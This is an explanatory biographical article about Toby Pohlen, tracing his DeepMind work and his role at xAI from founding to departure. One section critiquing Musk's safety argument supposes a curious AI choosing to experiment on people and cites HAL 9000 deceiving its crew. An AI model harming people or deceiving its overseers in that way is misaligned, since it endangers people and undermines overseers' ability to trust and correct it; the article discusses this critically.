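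The Gopher paper lists Pohlen as one of eight people, out of 80 authors, under "Model serving". It lists him under no other heading, so it does not credit him with Gopher's design, training or evaluation. Serving means running a trained model so that people and programs can send it text and get answers. This is a hard engineering problem for a model of Gopher's size. At two bytes each, its weights take up 560 gigabytes, more than thirty times the memory of one core of the chips that trained it, so the software has to spread every request over many cores.

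DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. It learned only by playing against itself, without searching ahead through possible moves. Its training aimed at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, because such a strategy is hard to exploit even when the opponent knows it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game, and came third in the rankings.

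Pohlen is the twentieth of 34 authors, and the three marked as lead authors are Julien Perolat, Bart de Vylder and Karl Tuyls. His place in the list confirms that he contributed but doesn't show what he did. Piot and Rémi Munos, two of his co-authors on the Atari paper, are also on the list.

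## What part did he play in founding and building xAI?

Pohlen joined xAI before its public launch and stayed for about three years. Most of his documented work was on the software that delivers Grok to users and developers. He also recruited engineers, especially in London, and led Macrohard at the very end of his time there.

### The founding

In March 2023, Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated a business called X.AI in Nevada, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). That month Musk also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI models. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing such a letter while speeding up his own project.

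The company's website went up on 12 July and listed twelve people, including Musk. Several of the eleven recruits knew one another's work from DeepMind. Babuschkin, Kroiss and Pohlen had all helped build AlphaStar there, Guodong Zhang had been a research scientist, and Jimmy Ba had been an intern. The AlphaStar connection plausibly explains how Pohlen came to xAI, but it is not known who approached whom.

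His "three years" at the company, counted back from February 2026, would put his arrival at about the time of the incorporation. A March 2025 post, stored by SuperX, is firmer evidence that he had joined by early July 2023. In it, Pohlen recalled that Musk had invited the founding team and its partners to Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas, a few days before the announcement. The group talked about engineering until late and agreed on xAI's mission statement there. Pohlen was therefore present for that decision, though he didn't say who had proposed the wording.

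The founders introduced themselves at an audio event on Twitter on 14 July. The date comes from *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, a forum post that also reproduces a summary of the discussion, which it attributes to xAI. The summary mostly covers Musk's remarks. It includes a point about mathematics from Greg Yang, another founder, but omits Pohlen's introduction.

That introduction is also the best evidence of why he joined. He said he looked forward to building products and features that would bring the benefits of AI to all members of society, and that accessible, useful AI would be good for everyone. Kroiss had said something similar a few minutes earlier about tools people could use for their own research. Others gave different reasons. Kyle Kosic, for example, wanted competition because he feared a few companies would monopolise AI.

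### Musk's case for a curious AI

Musk used the event to set out an argument about safety. He thought the safest AI would be one that was "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, for roughly this reason:

1. xAI would build an AI whose purpose was to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI would value whatever was most interesting to study.
3. Humanity is much more interesting than its absence. Musk said he was a huge fan of Mars, but that Mars was far less interesting than an Earth with people on it.
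4. The AI would therefore want humanity to continue.

The weak point is the last step. Musk compared a world with people to a world without them, but a powerful AI would have many more options than those two. Suppose it could learn 100 units of something from leaving humanity alone, 120 from running experiments on people, and 1 from an empty planet. It would prefer leaving humanity alone to an empty planet, as Musk argued, but it would choose the experiments over both. Biologists, for example, find mice interesting and experiment on them. Musk's conclusion follows only if an AI would learn the most from people living freely, and he gave no reason to think so.

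It is also unclear how to build such an AI. Engineers already use a simple form of curiosity in reinforcement learning, a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. DeepMind's Agent57 used one on Atari games. This kind of bonus makes a program explore, but it doesn't make the program care what happens to what it finds.

Musk's second argument was that truth is a safer goal for an AI than morality. If developers program a particular morality into an AI, he said, someone can invert it and get the opposite. He called this the Waluigi problem, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. He believed that an AI that kept to reality would be impossible to invert because physics has no opposite.

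This conflates facts with what a program does with them. Training could give a program +1 for every true answer to a yes-or-no question and −1 for every false one. With the signs swapped, the same procedure would produce a program that always gives the false answer. To be wrong every time, it needs exactly the same information as the truthful program. A program that gives only true answers can also help a poisoner.

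Musk had a better argument for honesty itself. He gave the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he said killed the crew because its orders forced it to lie to them. People who oversee an AI depend on what it tells them, so an AI trained to deceive is harder to control. This is a good reason to want truthful AI, but it doesn't support the claim that curiosity would protect people.

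Besides relying on curiosity, Musk asked at the same event for a regulator to act as a referee. He said that a delay of six to twelve months in reaching human-level AI would be acceptable if it made AI significantly safer. xAI had also taken on Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser.

### What Pohlen himself has said

None of this should be attributed to Pohlen. He may have taken part in the discussion after the introductions, but only his own introduction can safely be credited to him.

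He described xAI's purpose most clearly in a post on 8 July 2024. He liked the mission statement, "understand the universe", and took "universe" as a metaphor for everything, meaning that the AI's knowledge should be all-encompassing. He took "understand" to mean that xAI was building AI "specifically to advance human understanding." Pohlen's emphasis was on people understanding more, whereas in Musk's safety argument the AI does the understanding and people are something for it to study. xAI's announcement of Grok, quoted by Fortune (2023), was close to Pohlen's version, describing tools to "assist humanity in its quest for understanding and knowledge".

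SuperX stores 22 of Pohlen's roughly 895 posts, and none of the 22 discusses AI safety, AI regulation or the idea of a maximally curious AI. That sample is too small to show that he never wrote about them. One stored post touches on government policy. On 24 December 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called freedom of speech the foundation of European democracy. Pohlen replied the next day: "That's great to hear and a welcome change. When will you start?" His sarcastic reply is about speech, so it is weak evidence of his views on AI law.

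When Pohlen listed his worries about AI in April 2025, the first was a problem of product design. He wrote that models were getting pretty good, but the "bandwidth" between people and AI was very low. Compared with a Google search, he wrote, AI questions and answers had lower entropy and higher latency. Entropy measures how much information a message carries, and latency is the waiting time. A reply that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities carries 3 bits of information, so the user receives 3 bits per second if it arrives after one second, but only half a bit per second if it takes six. A slow, wordy chatbot can therefore be less useful than its knowledge would suggest. This concern fits the interest in usable products he had expressed at the launch.

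He took a similar view of robots. Commenting in May 2025 on a post about Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, he said that many people overlooked the real engineering task of making it reliably, cheaply and in large numbers. He called this "infinitely harder" than building a single prototype.

### The first Grok

xAI announced Grok in early November 2023. Pohlen described the last day and a half before the launch in a post of March 2026, which Business Insider reported in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out*. At 1:30 a.m. on 3 November, he wrote, Musk told the company's group chat that everyone would have to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. At that point xAI had a "somewhat fine-tuned base model and a half-baked UI". A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, and fine-tuning trains it further for a purpose such as answering questions.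 The team divided up the work and announced Grok the following evening.

The team thus spent the 36 hours finishing a product around a model that had already been trained. The launch was also limited, with a waiting list and early access only for verified X users, according to Fortune. Pohlen described the team's work without singling out his own share, so his account is good evidence that he was there but weak evidence of which parts he built.

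His lesson was to "grind with purpose". He argued that a small, skilled and motivated team can beat larger competitors when both the goal and the way to reach it are completely clear. He also warned against working late to be seen and against confusing "pain with progress". The first Grok project had that clarity to an unusual degree, since the goal was a launch and the deadline was a day and a half away. Research has it much less often, because nobody knows in advance which method will work. He was also recalling one successful sprint more than two years later, which can't show whether the same pace does more good than harm over years.

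### The programming interface and other tools

Pohlen's posts link him most closely to xAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive its answers without using the chat window. On 15 November 2023, less than two weeks after Grok launched, he wrote that xAI had opened an API to a few partner accounts. In October 2024 he called building a scalable API from scratch "a massive effort" and introduced a list of his favourite engineering highlights.

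Two weeks later he published a roadmap. The immediate items included better documentation, more serving capacity, a model that could handle images, and automatic increases in rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send. Further off were fine-tuning, access to real-time information, and two features that mainly save computation:

- **Prompt caching** stores the model's work on text that it has already processed. If a company sends the same 50-page manual with each of 1,000 questions, the model can process the manual once and reuse the result.
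- **Batch inference** handles requests that nobody is waiting for. The provider can collect them and run them together when its machines have room.

This is the same kind of engineering as the model serving DeepMind credited to him on Gopher. By February 2025, xAI's developer console also had a command menu connected to Grok, which Pohlen demonstrated in a video.

In November 2023, he announced a feedback feature that also related to his earlier research. Users could rate a conversation as good or bad, or rewrite it entirely. A rating works like a reward in reinforcement learning, because it judges the result without showing a better one, while a rewritten conversation is closer to a demonstration. Pohlen said the feedback would help improve Grok, but did not say how xAI would use it in training.

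He usually wrote "we" in these posts, so they don't show who designed what. The evidence of his own involvement is strongest for the API, because he discussed its engineering as well as its release and interviewed people to work on it. He also publicised Grok 3, Grok 4 and the image generator Grok Imagine, but his links to company announcements aren't evidence that he built these products. The Memphis Flyer reported that he designed xAI's logo, but none of the 22 stored posts mentions it.

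### Recruiting in London

In March 2024 Pohlen announced that people could now work for xAI in London. The company wanted software engineers, and he promised that applicants would "get grilled in one of my coding interviews." In January 2025 he advertised another planned round of hiring in the city, praising xAI for having "virtually no meetings". A year later he posted a photograph from the start of a "London Grokathon". His X profile gives London as his location. He recruited for the London team and interviewed candidates, but the posts don't give him a formal title as its head.

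In April 2025 he was also hiring for the San Francisco Bay Area, looking for engineers to work on the Grok website and the API in C++ and Rust, two languages that give programmers close control over memory. The first interview took 15 minutes. He also published some of his old interview questions, including why a program can go through an array faster than a linked list, even though the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of both.

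An array is faster to read through because its items sit side by side in memory. A typical processor fetches 64 bytes at a time, so one fetch brings in eight 8-byte numbers, and the processor can also predict that it will need the next block soon. In a linked list, each item stores the address of the next one, which may be anywhere in memory, so the processor often has to wait for one fetch to finish before it can find the next item. A candidate who had learned only the textbook theory would say that the two were equally fast. Candidates who understand how the machine runs the code have an advantage on this question, and that understanding matters a good deal for a service that has to answer many requests at once.

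### Macrohard and his departure

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Nine days later, Musk presented a new structure to the staff. Bloomberg listed its four areas as Grok's chat and voice products, coding, the video product Imagine, and Macrohard.

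Press descriptions of Macrohard vary. Bloomberg called it a software company run by digital agents, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, described an effort to build an agent that could do anything a white-collar worker can. The descriptions are compatible, because a software company without human staff would need agents that could handle office work as well as programming. But a company and an agent are very different things to build, and it is unclear which Pohlen was supposed to produce first.

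If Pohlen took over Macrohard at the meeting on 11 February, he led it for 15 days before he left on the 26th. By the middle of March the project was reportedly on "pause". Quiroz-Gutrierrez connected the pause with Pohlen's exit and the wider loss of staff, which is plausible, although the report came more than two weeks after his farewell. His tenure was too short to judge his leadership.

Pohlen gave no reason for leaving. In his farewell post, he thanked Musk for taking him on, praised the team's late nights, and summed up his own output as "thousands of PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code). The number suggests that he kept programming throughout, but it is a poor measure of how much he built because a pull request can be anything from a corrected typo to a new system.

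Musk's public explanations don't fit Pohlen's departure well. At a staff meeting in February, Musk said that some people were better suited to the early stages of a company than to the later ones, but Pohlen had just received a new job in the reorganisation. On 13 March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations. The Next Web took this as apparent support for the founders' decisions to leave, but it can't have prompted Pohlen's decision because he had left two weeks earlier.

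### The other founders

Pohlen was the seventh founder to leave. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) counted six departures when Ba resigned, and Business Today named the same six in its report on Pohlen. The table lists the eleven founders other than Musk.

| Founder | Left xAI | Reported reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | mid-2024 | joined OpenAI |
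| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | not stated |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | venture capital firm, later River AI |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | health |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | not stated |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | reported tension over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen | February 2026 | rest, no new job announced |
| Zihang Dai | by mid-March 2026 | later co-founded Epochal |
| Guodong Zhang | by mid-March 2026 | later co-founded Epochal |
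| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | later co-founded Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | March 2026 | not stated |

In July 2024 Pohlen wrote that xAI had set out to gain an advantage in data, talent and computing power, and that it now had all three. By 28 March 2026 all eleven recruits had reportedly left. The Next Web concluded that xAI's problems were organisational, since the company had plenty of money and one of the world's largest AI computing clusters. The number of departures makes that a reasonable suspicion, but the individual reasons for leaving are too varied, and too often unknown, to prove it. Pohlen's public comments about the company were warm to the end.

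Several of his former colleagues have since started companies. Babuschkin's River AI raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, and Zhang put $100 million of his own money into Epochal, Constantin reported in November. Her article does not mention Pohlen, and it is not publicly known whether he has taken a job or started something of his own.
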